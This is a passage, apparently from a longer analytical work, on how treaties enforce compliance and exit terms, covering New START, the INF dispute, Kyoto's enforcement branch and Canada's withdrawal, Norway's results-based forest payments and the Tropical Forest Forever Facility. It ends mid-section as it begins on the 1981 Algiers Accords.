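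President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government had not formally answered it when New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. Only Moscow confirmed the discussions. Assistant Secretary Yeaw later said the United States had rejected the offer. The administration wants a treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage.

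Russia then made its restraint conditional. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on February 11 that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. As with its moratorium on shorter-range missiles, Russia would judge for itself whether the condition still held.

American officials have stressed that they could expand the country's nuclear forces. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force is ready to do both if ordered. Congress has provided $62 million toward reopening submarine missile tubes that the Navy closed to comply with New START. According to *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, the United States declared 800 launchers in 2023, the most the treaty allowed. Reopening even one tube would therefore put it over that limit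 unless it gave up another launcher.

Neither government appears to have announced an increase. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had not officially declared one but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve warheads, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia still appears to be below the limits, although they estimate that its land-based and submarine missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, which is already more than 1,550. Outside estimates are too rough to establish a difference of about fifty warheads.

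On November 20, the day after the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, Kommersant reported. The one-year period Putin offered ends in February 2027.

### When no one can rule on a breach

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 because of a dispute over whether Russia had tested a ground-launched missile with a banned range. The United States made the accusation in 2014, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so most of the evidence was American intelligence, and the United States did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until 2017.

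In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave more detail on the accusation. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had tested the 9M729 beyond that distance from a fixed launcher, then at shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon.

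In January 2019, Russia displayed the 9M729 missile's launcher and canister and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometers. American officials stayed away because a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. Both governments could then tell their own public that the other was lying. Debris found in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, but the INF Treaty was no longer in force.

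A neutral panel might have asked both sides for test records, but neither government had agreed to accept such a panel, and the United States would have had to reveal more about its sources. Better evidence alone would probably not have been enough, because someone still had to decide how much evidence justified ending a treaty.

Even good monitoring produces doubtful alarms. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will cheat this year, and its satellites raise an alarm 90% of the time when the rival cheats and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a true alarm is then 9% and the chance of a false one is 4.5%, so a third of all alarms are false. Ending a treaty at the first alarm would often be a mistake, but waiting for proof could leave the injured state exposed for years.

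A joint commission can't settle a dispute over compliance if one state stops attending, as Russia did in 2022. An international body that votes can reach a finding over the accused state's objection, as the IAEA's board did with Iran.

Drafters can make the decision easier by choosing a trigger both sides can see. Nobody disputed that Russia had stopped admitting inspectors and sending data, only whether it had a legal right to stop. The number of warheads on its missiles was much harder to establish. A treaty could therefore release one party from specified duties if the other refuses an inspection for, say, 30 days, except during pauses both accept, such as the one in 2020. The injured state would not need to prove what the closed site contained.

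## Setting penalties and exit terms

Unlike New START, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a committee that could rule a country in breach over its objection. The Protocol gave most developed countries an emissions allowance for 2008–2012, in units of one tonne of greenhouse gas, and a country that ran short could buy units from others. To judge compliance, the committee only had to compare a country's emissions with its units. But the penalty for missing a target was weak, and a country could escape it by leaving. Canada left in December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended.

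### Who ruled on a breach

The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) set up a Compliance Committee with two branches of ten members each, who serve as individuals and do not represent governments. The facilitative branch gives advice, helps arrange money and technical aid, and warns countries that seem likely to miss their targets. The enforcement branch decides whether a developed country has missed its target, broken the reporting rules or lost its right to trade units. A ruling needs three-quarters of the votes, including majorities of the members from developed and from developing countries, so neither group can rule against a country alone.

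If a country uses every chance to reply, a case takes about 35 weeks, or about 14 if it concerns only the right to trade. A country can appeal a ruling on its target only by arguing that the procedure was unfair. Three-quarters of the governments that vote must agree to send the ruling back.

### What a 100-tonne shortfall costs

Suppose a country has units for 1,000 tonnes and emits 1,100. Once expert reviewers have checked the final year's emissions, it gets 100 more days to buy the missing units. If it is still 100 tonnes short, the enforcement branch must do three things:

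- **Deduct tonnes:** The country loses 130 tonnes (1.3 × 100) from its allowance for the next period. An allowance of 1,000 would shrink to 870.
- **Demand a plan:** The country has three months to explain why it missed the target and how it will meet the next one. It then reports on its progress every year.
- **Stop sales:** The country can't sell units until it shows that it will meet its next target.

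The country in effect borrows 100 tonnes and repays 130, with no fine. If it repays after five years, the interest rate is about 5.4% a year. A government that discounts the future at a higher rate gains by overshooting, even if it intends to repay. With an annual discount factor of d = 0.9, 130 tonnes in five years is worth about 77 tonnes today, assuming the price of a unit stays the same.

The ban on selling has a different flaw. A country that has missed its target has no spare units to sell (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre 2013, *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*).

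### The cases so far

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven countries. According to the legal scholar Zahar, most of the early ones concerned institutional faults that the countries soon repaired. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had weaknesses in their systems for estimating emissions, and Canada had a problem with its registry, the electronic ledger for units.

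In April 2008, for example, the branch found that Greece had not maintained the arrangements and skilled staff it needed to measure its emissions, and suspended its right to trade emissions units. Greece submitted revised reports and plans in July and October, and the branch restored that right on November 13, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

Other cases took longer. Croatia's dispute over the size of its allowance began in 2009, and the branch was still dealing with it in the year to October 2012. The branch issued a final decision on Kazakhstan in June 2019 but was still working on that country in the period covered by the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2023). Slovakia, Monaco and Ukraine (for a second time) also came before the branch.

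The suspensions probably helped, because they immediately cut off a country's access to the market and the committee could impose them without the country's cooperation. But these were also easy cases, because hiring statisticians is much cheaper than cutting a country's emissions by a fifth.

The branch has apparently never applied the 130-tonne rule. The closest case, Liechtenstein's, reached it in May 2024. Liechtenstein had not set aside enough units to cover its emissions for the second period, 2013–2020. It said it would do so as soon as the system allowed, and a decision was expected that September, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2024). Even if Liechtenstein had refused, the branch would have had nothing to deduct the tonnes from, because governments never agreed on a third period. The 1.3 rate covered only the first period's excess, and governments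 would have had to amend the treaty to set another. By 2024, some seats on the committee had been empty since 2019 because nobody had been nominated to fill them.

### Canada's exit

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below the 1990 level. The House of Commons backed ratification by 195 votes to 77 in 2002, although the United States had rejected the treaty the year before. Forecasts at the time put Canada's 2010 emissions at 809 million tonnes, about 240 million more than the target allowed. The Liberal governments of the next few years relied mostly on voluntary programs.

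The Conservatives took office in 2006 without a majority in Parliament. Their leader, Stephen Harper, had called Kyoto a "socialist scheme to suck money out of rich countries". He said Canada would stay in the treaty but would not try to meet the target.

In 2007 Canada's Parliament passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required the government to publish a yearly plan with measures that would meet the target, and an auditor to check its progress at least every two years. The final audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2012), reported that the expected emissions cuts for 2008–2012 had shrunk from 282 million tonnes in the 2007 plan to 27 million in the 2011 plan. More than 85% of the cuts in the 2009 plan depended on industrial regulations that the government never put into effect. The auditor expected Canada to exceed its five-year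 limit of 2,792 million tonnes by about 805 million. The plans therefore broke the Act, but the audits led to no penalty.

The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011. On December 12, just after a climate conference in Durban, Environment Minister Peter Kent announced that Canada would leave the Protocol, and the UN received formal notice on December 15. Article 27 let a country withdraw on a year's notice once it had been a party for three years, so Canada's membership ended on December 15, 2012. The Implementation Act was still in force when Canada gave notice, but the government said withdrawal was not a matter for Parliament and held no vote. Parliament repealed the Act in 2012.

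The committee could do little. In February 2012 the facilitative branch sent Canada an early warning. Canada replied that it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance, so there was "little value in further engagement", according to the UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014). The facilitative branch then closed the matter. In July 2013 the enforcement branch could not agree whether to take it up.

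### What the C$14 billion was

Kent said that staying in the Kyoto Protocol would mean either drastic measures, such as taking every vehicle off Canadian roads, or "the transfer of $14 BILLION from Canadian taxpayers to other countries". *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, printed the full statement but described the sum as penalties. *Canada Out of Kyoto Protocol, Cites Failure of Climate Change Treaty*, in the International Business Times, called it a fine of $13.5 billion.

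Kyoto had no financial penalties. The C$14 billion was an estimate of what Canada would have had to spend on foreign carbon credits to meet its target, according to a Globe and Mail report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol* (2011). That is a plausible price for the credits, at about C$17 for each of the 805 million tonnes by which Canada was expected to exceed its target.

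Canada could have avoided spending the C$14 billion without leaving the Kyoto Protocol. If it had stayed and missed its target by 805 million tonnes, it would have lost 1.3 times that amount, or about 1,047 million tonnes, from its next allowance. If its yearly limit had otherwise stayed at about 558 million tonnes for the eight years of the second period, the deduction would have lowered the limit to about 428 million, compared with the 690 million Canada emitted in 2009. This severe penalty would have applied only if Canada had agreed to a second target, which it had no duty to do.

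### Why the penalty did not hold Canada

The economist Scott Barrett had identified this weakness in 2003. Fjellvang (2015), in *Why did Canada withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol?*, summarizes five of his objections:

1. A country can keep postponing the extra cuts from one period to the next.
2. It can bargain for a generous allowance in the next period to make up for the deduction.
3. Only the offending country can carry out the punishment.
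4. The penalties are not legally binding, because governments never adopted them as an amendment.
5. A country can escape them all by withdrawing.

In the 100-tonne example, the second objection is that a country expecting to lose 130 tonnes can refuse any allowance below 1,130 tonnes, which cancels the penalty. The fifth objection applies even to countries that only might leave. If a government sees a 30% chance that it will be out of the treaty when the deduction falls due, it expects to repay only 91 of the 130 tonnes (0.7 × 130), less than the 100 it borrowed.

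Barrett's argument explains why Canada lost so little by leaving, but not why it was the only country to leave when every other country could have withdrawn from the first period on the same terms. Fjellvang, who interviewed people close to the negotiations, attributes the withdrawal mainly to the change of government, the rising cost of compliance and resistance from oil-producing provinces.

Oil averaged about $25 a barrel when Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and almost $100 by the end of 2011, which made it much more profitable to produce oil from Alberta's oil sands and emit the resulting greenhouse gases. Canada's provinces control their own natural resources, so Ottawa could not easily limit the industry. Voters did not insist on limits either. In a 2011 poll, 42% of Canadians named the economy and jobs as the country's most important issue, and 7% named the environment.

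Kent stressed that other countries weren't doing their part. He said Kyoto covered neither the United States nor China, the two largest emitters, and that its share of global emissions had fallen from less than 30% to less than 13%. (China was a party but had no target.) The American absence was a real problem for Canada, which sent 71% of its exports to the United States in 2011 and feared that its companies would lose business to competitors that did not have to limit their emissions. But Canada had ratified after the United States dropped out, so the American absence cannot fully explain why it withdrew.

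The two accounts are fairly compatible. Politics and oil explain why the government did not want to comply, and the lack of an exit penalty explains why it could avoid complying with so few consequences.

If Kyoto's penalties were so weak, it is harder to explain why Canada left just before the committee could judge it. Some of Fjellvang's interviewees thought an official finding of breach would have looked worse than a legal withdrawal. If so, the compliance system had some force, but it pushed Canada out of the treaty instead of toward its target. The government may also have waited for its majority, or hoped for what one interviewee called "a quiet exit".

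Canada's reputation does not seem to have suffered much. Britain and China criticized the decision, but Canada still reached a political agreement with the EU on a trade deal in October 2013. It also kept first place in a 2012 ranking of countries' reputations, though the ranking measured media statements and public opinion in 50 countries, so it is weak evidence of whether governments still trusted Canada's climate promises. Still, Canada's experience suggests that the reputational collateral Guzman describes is weaker when a state can leave one agreement without damaging its others.

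### The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to penalize countries that did not join. Its parties had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop selling to them. They also had to restrict imports from non-parties of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions if the parties found that it was keeping to the treaty's limits anyway.

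The Montreal Protocol let a party leave on a year's notice. But a country that left would become a non-party, and the remaining parties would restrict trade with it, which they could do without its cooperation.

Trade restrictions on countries outside a treaty impose a larger penalty as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 10 a year by staying out and loses 1 a year in trade for every party to the treaty. With six parties it does better outside, but with fifteen it does better to join. The restrictions can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if it expects enough others to.

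Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, so the parties seldom had to restrict trade with anyone. How much the restrictions contributed to this is unclear, because companies also developed substitutes for the chemicals, and from the early 1990s a fund helped developing countries with their costs.

The same approach would be much harder to use for climate change, because the Montreal Protocol dealt with a limited list of chemicals, while producing almost anything emits some greenhouse gas. A simple tariff on a lagging country's exports would not require tracing the emissions in each product. It would also do less harm to bystanders than retaliating with extra pollution, though the countries imposing it would pay higher prices.

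A tariff only works as a penalty if the countries imposing it are important customers of the country they want to punish. The Kyoto parties could have taxed at most 29% of Canada's exports, because the rest went to the United States, which was not a party. America's absence made Canada's target harder to meet and would also have made it harder to punish Canada for missing it.

### Writing better exit terms

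Kyoto's notice period was too short for the length of the commitment. Canada could watch its emissions for nearly four of the five years before deciding whether to leave, and its exit took effect before anyone could judge the result. The auditor expected the committee to assess the first period in 2015 and 2016, so keeping Canada in until then would have required a notice period of more than three years. A simpler rule would hold a country that gives notice during a commitment period answerable for the whole period.

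A long notice period is more dangerous in an arms treaty than in other agreements, because an honest state could be trapped while its rival builds weapons. The ABM Treaty let the United States leave on six months' notice. But a treaty can let a state suspend its restraint quickly if a rival refuses an inspection, and still make a state that leaves for its own reasons wait several years.

The treaty should also say which duties survive exit. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves obligations "created through the execution of the treaty" before a state leaves, but the UNFCCC's lawyers could not tell whether this preserved even Canada's reporting duties. Other treaties are clearer. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that leaves must still meet financial and contractual obligations it has already incurred. The Espoo Convention, on environmental damage across borders,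 continues to apply to projects already under review when a state leaves.

A similar clause in Kyoto would have kept Canada responsible for its excess emissions, but Canada might still have refused to make up for them. According to the UNFCCC note, the enforcement branch would have had no legal recourse if Canada had refused even to submit a plan. A duty that survives exit therefore needs a penalty that the remaining parties control, such as trade restrictions or the loss of a deposit, which the section on deposits covers.

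Penalties should also fall soon after the breach. Canada emitted 732 million tonnes in 2008, about 174 million more than its average yearly limit under the Kyoto Protocol. At C$17 a tonne, covering the excess would have cost about C$3 billion. If the treaty had settled accounts every year, Canada would have faced that bill in 2010, when the 2008 data came out, instead of a C$14 billion bill near the end of the commitment period. It might have paid, or it might have left sooner, which would at least have given the other members more time to respond.

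If breaking the rules saves a country C$14 billion and there is only an even chance that the others will impose the penalty, the penalty has to cost more than C$28 billion to deter it. Few governments would sign a treaty with a penalty that large. Guzman's point about harsh penalties applies here, since each government has to weigh the chance that it will be the one that fails to comply.

Hovi and colleagues argue that a demanding climate treaty needs incentives to join, to stay and to comply. If it punishes only missed targets, countries that expect to miss theirs can leave. If it also punishes leaving, they can refuse to join. Hovi and colleagues doubt that governments will ever agree to all three incentives, because the UN climate talks run on consensus, so the most reluctant countries can block any penalty that might apply to them.

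Penalties for staying out don't require the agreement of the countries that would suffer them. A small group could accept strict rules for itself and then restrict trade with outsiders. Hovi and colleagues think China and the United States together would have the economic power to do this for climate change, but do not expect the two countries to agree on it.

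## Paying another state after results are verified

States can pay another state for meeting a target instead of penalizing it for missing one. In a results-based payment, the donor pays only after somebody has measured and verified an agreed result, so it never needs a refund. Norway has probably tried this more than any other country, mostly by paying tropical countries to clear less forest, since clearing releases carbon dioxide. UN climate negotiators call the idea REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

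### From tonnes to dollars

The usual formula is short:

payment = price × (verified reduction − reserve)

The reduction is the gap between a country's measured emissions and its reference level, an estimate of what it would have emitted without the deal. The reserve is a share of the reduction that nobody pays for, in case the measurements are wrong or the forest later burns.

To calculate Norway's first payment to Indonesia, the two governments compared Indonesia's forest emissions in 2016–17 with their 2006–2016 average, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia to receive $56 million from Norway for reducing emissions* (2020). They set aside 35% of the reduction for uncertainty, other risks and Indonesia's own ambition, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway will pay 530 million NOK for reduced deforestation in Indonesia*. That left 11.2 million tonnes, for which Norway owed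 $56 million at $5 a tonne.

Norway paid $5 a tonne for 11.2 million tonnes, which was 65% of Indonesia's reduction. The full reduction was therefore about 17.2 million tonnes, and Norway paid about $3.25 for each tonne Indonesia cut. The $5 price came from earlier forest deals with other countries, according to *Indonesia Reduces Deforestation, Norway to Pay Up*, an article from the World Resources Institute, a research organization. It was not an estimate of what the cuts cost Indonesia.

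Measurement mattered more than price in setting the payment. Indonesia's first report would have earned payment for only 4.8 million tonnes, or $24 million, but independent verifiers more than doubled that amount.

### The recipient has to trust the donor

Under results-based payment, the recipient restrains itself first and fears that the donor won't pay, whereas the main fear in most of the bargains described so far is that a rival will cheat. The commitment problem remains, but the risk shifts from the donor to the recipient, which is often the poorer of the two.

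Suppose a country must spend $3 to avoid a tonne of emissions from clearing a forest, and a donor offers $5. If the country values money next year at 90% of money now, a payment that arrives after a year is worth $4.50 today. A 20% chance that the donor never pays lowers this to $3.60, which still makes the deal worth taking. But if the payment is certain but takes five years to arrive, it is worth only $2.95 today, and the country would do better to clear the forest.

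Norway pledged Indonesia up to $1 billion in 2010, but the two governments did not settle the payment rules until February 2019. By then Norway had spent about 13% of the pledge on supporting Indonesia's efforts, according to the Norwegian government's *Indonesia reports reduced deforestation, triggering first carbon payment from Norway*. So the deal never depended wholly on results. It could hardly have done so, because a government needs staff and satellite data before it has any results to be paid for.

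In May 2020 Norway announced that it would pay Indonesia $56 million for reduced emissions, but its ambassador said the money would not be transferred until Indonesia's new environment fund was fully operational (Tempo's *Norway to Grant Indonesia $56mn over Reduced Emissions*). In September 2021 Indonesia ended the agreement, complaining that Norway had not paid. The two governments made a new deal a year later. On October 19, 2022, they signed a contribution agreement that gave Norway ten working days to transfer the money (Mongabay's *In new climate deal, Norway will pay Indonesia $56 million* (2022)).

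The new deal also covers part of the reductions in the next three forest years under the existing measurement rules, and later years under updated ones, according to the Norwegian government's *New bilateral partnership between Indonesia and Norway*. Indonesia had little leverage except walking away, which seems to have worked tolerably well, but a ten-day payment deadline in the 2010 agreement would have been much better.

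### The agreements so far

| Agreement | Offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway and Brazil (Amazon Fund), 2008 | Up to $1 billion by 2015 | Norway completed the billion in 2015, froze payments in 2019 and resumed them after the fund restarted in 2023 |
| Norway and Guyana, 2009 | Up to $250 million by 2015 | Guyana earned most of it |
| Norway and Indonesia, 2010 | Up to $1 billion | Indonesia ended the deal in 2021; Norway agreed in 2022 to pay the first $56 million for results |
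| Green Climate Fund pilot, 2017 | $500 million | The fund committed almost all of it to eight countries by late 2020 |

The Nordic Page's *Norway Pays One Billion Dollar to Brazil for Reduced Deforestation* (2015) reported that Norway had completed its first pledge to Brazil. Norway kept paying after that. The money goes to Brazil's national development bank, which spends it on forest projects.

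In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the Amazon Fund. Norway responded in August by withholding about 300 million kroner, roughly $33 million at the time. About 3 billion reais that donors had already paid stayed in the bank, unavailable to new projects. Annual clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometers in 2018 to about 13,000 in 2021.

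Norway stopped paying, so it lost no money on the new clearing, but the freeze didn't slow the clearing. Thirty-three million dollars is very little compared with Brazil's farm exports, and an offer to pay for restraint doesn't influence a government that doesn't want to restrain itself. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund on his first day in office, January 1, 2023. In November 2026, after clearing had fallen 70% in four years, Norway promised another 600 million kroner (about $60 million), according to the Norwegian government's *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (2026).

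The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up under the UN climate convention, also paid $5 a tonne. Brazil received the first award, $96.5 million, in February 2019. The money was for emissions reductions in 2014 and 2015, so Brazil collected it as forest clearing was accelerating.

### Whether the payments changed anything

A country may earn a payment for something it would have done anyway. This is hardest to judge in the Amazon. Annual forest clearing there fell from about 27,800 square kilometers in 2004 to about 4,600 in 2012, but almost two-thirds of that drop came before the Amazon Fund existed. Brazil had already tightened enforcement and created new reserves, and soybean traders had agreed not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared land.

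The recent fall in clearing looks similar. At $5 a tonne, and at the 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare that the Amazon Fund has traditionally assumed, $60 million buys about 330 square kilometers of avoided clearing. Clearing fell by roughly 8,000 square kilometers a year between 2022 and 2026. Norway is paying for about 4% of that, so the money is closer to a thank-you than to payment for the whole reduction. It may still help a president who wants to protect the forest win arguments at home, though that effect is hard to measure.

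The Green Climate Fund's board approved the pilot in October 2017, but the pilot paid for emissions reductions dating back to 2014, so it could not have caused many of them. At best, paying for past reductions made the next offer more believable.

The best evidence that these payments have an effect comes from Guyana. In *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions in a high forest cover, low deforestation country*, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) compared Guyana after the deal began with a "synthetic" Guyana, a weighted blend of other countries whose earlier record resembled Guyana's. Between 2010 and 2015 the real Guyana lost 35% less tree cover than the synthetic one, avoiding about 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Gold mining drives most of the clearing in Guyana, and the payments seem to have weakened the effect of rising gold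 prices. Tree cover loss rose again after the payments ended.

That is a real effect, but Norway didn't get it for $5 a tonne. The study credits the deal with 12.8 million tonnes, which would cost $64 million at that price. Norway had offered up to $250 million, or almost $20 a tonne. The difference comes mainly from the reference level.

### Arguments over the reference level

Guyana had been clearing only about 0.03% of its forest a year, so a reference level based on its own past would have left almost no reductions for Norway to pay for. The two countries instead set the level at 0.275%, about nine times Guyana's rate, by averaging that rate with a developing-country rate of 0.52%.

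With 18.5 million hectares of forest, Guyana could have raised its clearing to 0.05% a year and still shown a reduction of about 41,600 hectares against its reference level. At 367 tonnes a hectare and $5 a tonne, it would have earned about $76 million a year before any deductions, even though its clearing had risen by two-thirds. The negotiators knew this, so they cut the payments once clearing passed 0.056% and stopped them altogether at 0.1%, a limit that probably mattered more than the reference level.

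There is a fair argument for a generous baseline. If only countries with high past deforestation can earn money, a country that has protected its forest has a reason to start clearing it. But the payment then rewards keeping the forest, and calling it payment for an emissions reduction makes the tonnes look more certain than they are.

A baseline averaged from a country's own past can credit it for reductions that the payments did not cause. The Amazon Fund used a ten-year average that it updated every five years, starting with 1996–2005, when clearing averaged about 19,600 square kilometers a year. In 2006 clearing was about 14,300, and the difference was worth close to $1 billion under the formula, before Norway had pledged anything. Updating the average can also make a country's results look better after a surge in clearing. By Brazil's official figures, the average was about 7,100 square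 kilometers for 2011–2020 but about 8,900 for 2016–2025, which includes all of the Bolsonaro years. Under the same rule, that higher average would make Brazil's later results look better.

Drafters can also exclude some emissions from the calculation of results. The Green Climate Fund paid Indonesia $103.8 million for its 2014–2016 results, although the calculation left out the enormous peat fires of 2015.

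### Forests that burn later, and logging that moves

Once the donor has paid, it again bears the risk, because a forest that survived 2017 can burn in 2027 and the recipient is unlikely to return the money. The World Economic Forum's *Norway is now paying Indonesia for not cutting down trees* (2019) reported that after Indonesia's first good year, the director of Rainforest Foundation Norway wanted to see "a trend and not a one-year event".

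The reserve only partly protects the donor against later losses. Indonesia's covered about 6 million of the 17.2 million tonnes. If fires later released more than 6 million tonnes of what Indonesia had saved, Norway would have paid for some reductions that no longer existed. Yearly payments also help, because a country that expects money next year has something to lose. Guyana's experience after the payments ended suggests that restraint lasts only as long as the payments do, so the donor should budget for continuing payments.

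Forest clearing can also move elsewhere. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and earns $50 million, but logging that moves across the border adds 3 million tonnes. The donor has then paid $7.14 for each tonne avoided, rather than $5. Donors prefer national figures to those for single projects because national figures include logging that moves from one province to another, but they still miss logging that moves abroad. Roopsind and colleagues suggest a program covering several neighboring countries.

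The payments to Brazil cover only the Amazon, not the whole country. In the year to July 2023, clearing in the Amazon fell by about a fifth, while clearing in the Cerrado, the savanna next to it, rose by about 3%. Farmers may have moved from the Amazon to the Cerrado, although the Cerrado's own soybean boom could also explain the increase. A donor that measures clearing only in the Amazon wouldn't find out whether they had moved.

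Donors also have to answer for where the money goes. In November 2026, Norway's Auditor General criticized how the climate ministry managed its forest aid. The minister, Sigrun Aasland, accepted that the management could improve but said the criticism was wrong on important points (Bolle 2026, *Svarer på kritikken*).

### Paying for standing forest

Brazil designed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) to pay forest countries from investment income instead of donors' yearly budgets, and launched it at the Belém climate summit in November 2025. Governments and charities would lend the fund $25 billion for decades, and private investors would buy $100 billion of its bonds. The fund would invest all $125 billion, for example in the bonds of emerging-market governments and companies (Koop (2026), in *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año*). Forest countries would share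 what was left after the fund paid its lenders.

The plan is to pay about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest, or about $4 billion a year for a billion hectares, with deductions for each hectare lost. No one has to estimate how much a country would otherwise have cleared (the reference level), which avoids most of the arguments over that figure. But the plan will also pay countries for remote forest that nobody was going to clear.

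The recipient still acts first, but it now has to rely on the bond market as well as the donors. Suppose private investors want 5% and governments 4%, so the fund owes its lenders $6 billion a year. To pay out another $4 billion, it must earn $10 billion, an 8% return. If it earns 6%, only $1.5 billion is left for forests. If it earns 4%, it is $1 billion short, and the governments take the loss because their loans rank below the bonds. These rates are invented, but they show why economists quoted by Development Today have called the fund a gamble.

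*The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), by the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, calls the fund a "false solution" and objects to its reliance on private investment and on the debt of poorer countries. The objection about debt has some force, because if the fund earns its money from emerging-market bonds, taxpayers in one developing country will pay for some of the rewards to another.

### Norway's offer to the other donors

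The TFFF also contains a conditional pledge among the donors themselves. Norway offered to lend up to 30 billion kroner, or $3 billion, in stages until 2035, with repayment by 2075. The Norwegian government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026) lists four conditions:

1. Sponsor countries must mobilize at least $10 billion by the end of 2026.
2. Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total.
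3. The funding model must be sustainable, with an acceptable level of risk for Norway's loan.
4. The Norwegian Parliament must approve.

The first two are much better than the EU's "comparable" efforts because they use numbers, and the first also has a date. The third is as vague as the Copenhagen pledges, and only Norway judges whether it is met.

By mid-November 2026 the total stood at about $8.4 billion, Aasland told Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*, a Norwegian commentary. That figure includes Norway's full $3 billion, but Norway's second condition limits its loan to 20% of the total, which is $2 billion if the total is $10 billion. The other donors have pledged about $5.4 billion and need to reach $8 billion, so the gap is closer to $2.6 billion than $1.6 billion, unless Norway is willing to count money that this condition stops it from lending. For Norway to lend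 the full $3 billion, the total would have to reach $15 billion.

Much of the $5.4 billion is conditional too:

| Donor | Pledge | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | $1 billion | Brazil going ahead with its own contribution |
| Britain | £400 million ($541 million) | Due diligence, including a review of the fund's final size, and a say in oversight |
| Netherlands | Up to $500 million over ten years | Conditions that its government expects to settle around mid-2027 |

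These terms come from Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026), Argus' *UK to loan $541mn to tropical forest preservation fund* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026). Canada added up to C$560 million (about $390 million) on November 15. Soon after the launch, reddmonitor argued in *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion* that Norway's money should not count as committed. The $2 billion in that title came almost entirely from Brazil and Indonesia, and Indonesia has since said it is waiting for Brazil.

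Norway is waiting for the total, Britain wants to see the final size, and Indonesia is waiting for Brazil. Heitzig and colleagues' mechanism would resolve this by finding the largest set of contributions that meets every donor's conditions, but the donors have made announcements instead of filing the rules it would need. The Dutch answer will come about six months after Norway's deadline.

Norway could have promised one dollar for every four from other donors, which would keep its share at 20%. With $5.4 billion from others, it would owe $1.35 billion today, and each further dollar from them would add 25 cents. Under the actual terms, a new dollar from another donor brings nothing from Norway until the others' total reaches $8 billion, when Norway owes $2 billion at once. Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025) reports policy analysts'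 warning that a small fund might not be able to compete with the profits from clearing, and Norway reasonably doesn't want to lend to a fund too small to work.

Parliamentary approval may be the harder condition to meet. *Norwegian government heads for a risky parliamentary showdown on TFFF* (Amland, 2026) reported that all four opposition parties refused in June 2026 to let the minority Labour government commit the money. An adviser to one of the parties said the state could lose the entire loan. The government promised not to sign anything binding until Parliament had approved the funds, and in November it was still assessing the risk. Other donors therefore can't be sure that reaching $10 billion would release Norway's loan, so they have less reason to help reach it.

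The deadline has its own credibility problem, because Norway might well extend it instead of withdrawing. Norway leads the fund jointly with Brazil, and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre told the November climate summit that he hoped to reach $10 billion "and to increase from there through next year". Donors who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

The fund has not yet paid any forest countries, and Koop reports that the first payments are unlikely before 2028. Negotiators are still settling how to monitor and penalize forest degradation, which is damage short of clearing. Until they agree, a country protecting its forest today can't work out what it will earn.

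## Using deposits and third-party custody between states

A state that has to act first is safer if a third party already holds the payment it is owed. Indonesia lacked this protection, because Norway still held the money Indonesia was waiting for. A custodian can also hold a deposit that a state loses if it breaks its word. Governments have rarely agreed to either arrangement. The best-known exception is the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran in January 1981.

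### The Algiers Accords

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979. Ten days later President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States and in American banks abroad. Each government now held something the other wanted, and neither would go first. They would not negotiate face to face either, so Algeria mediated and issued the terms as its own declaration on January 19, 1981. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its annex set out these steps:

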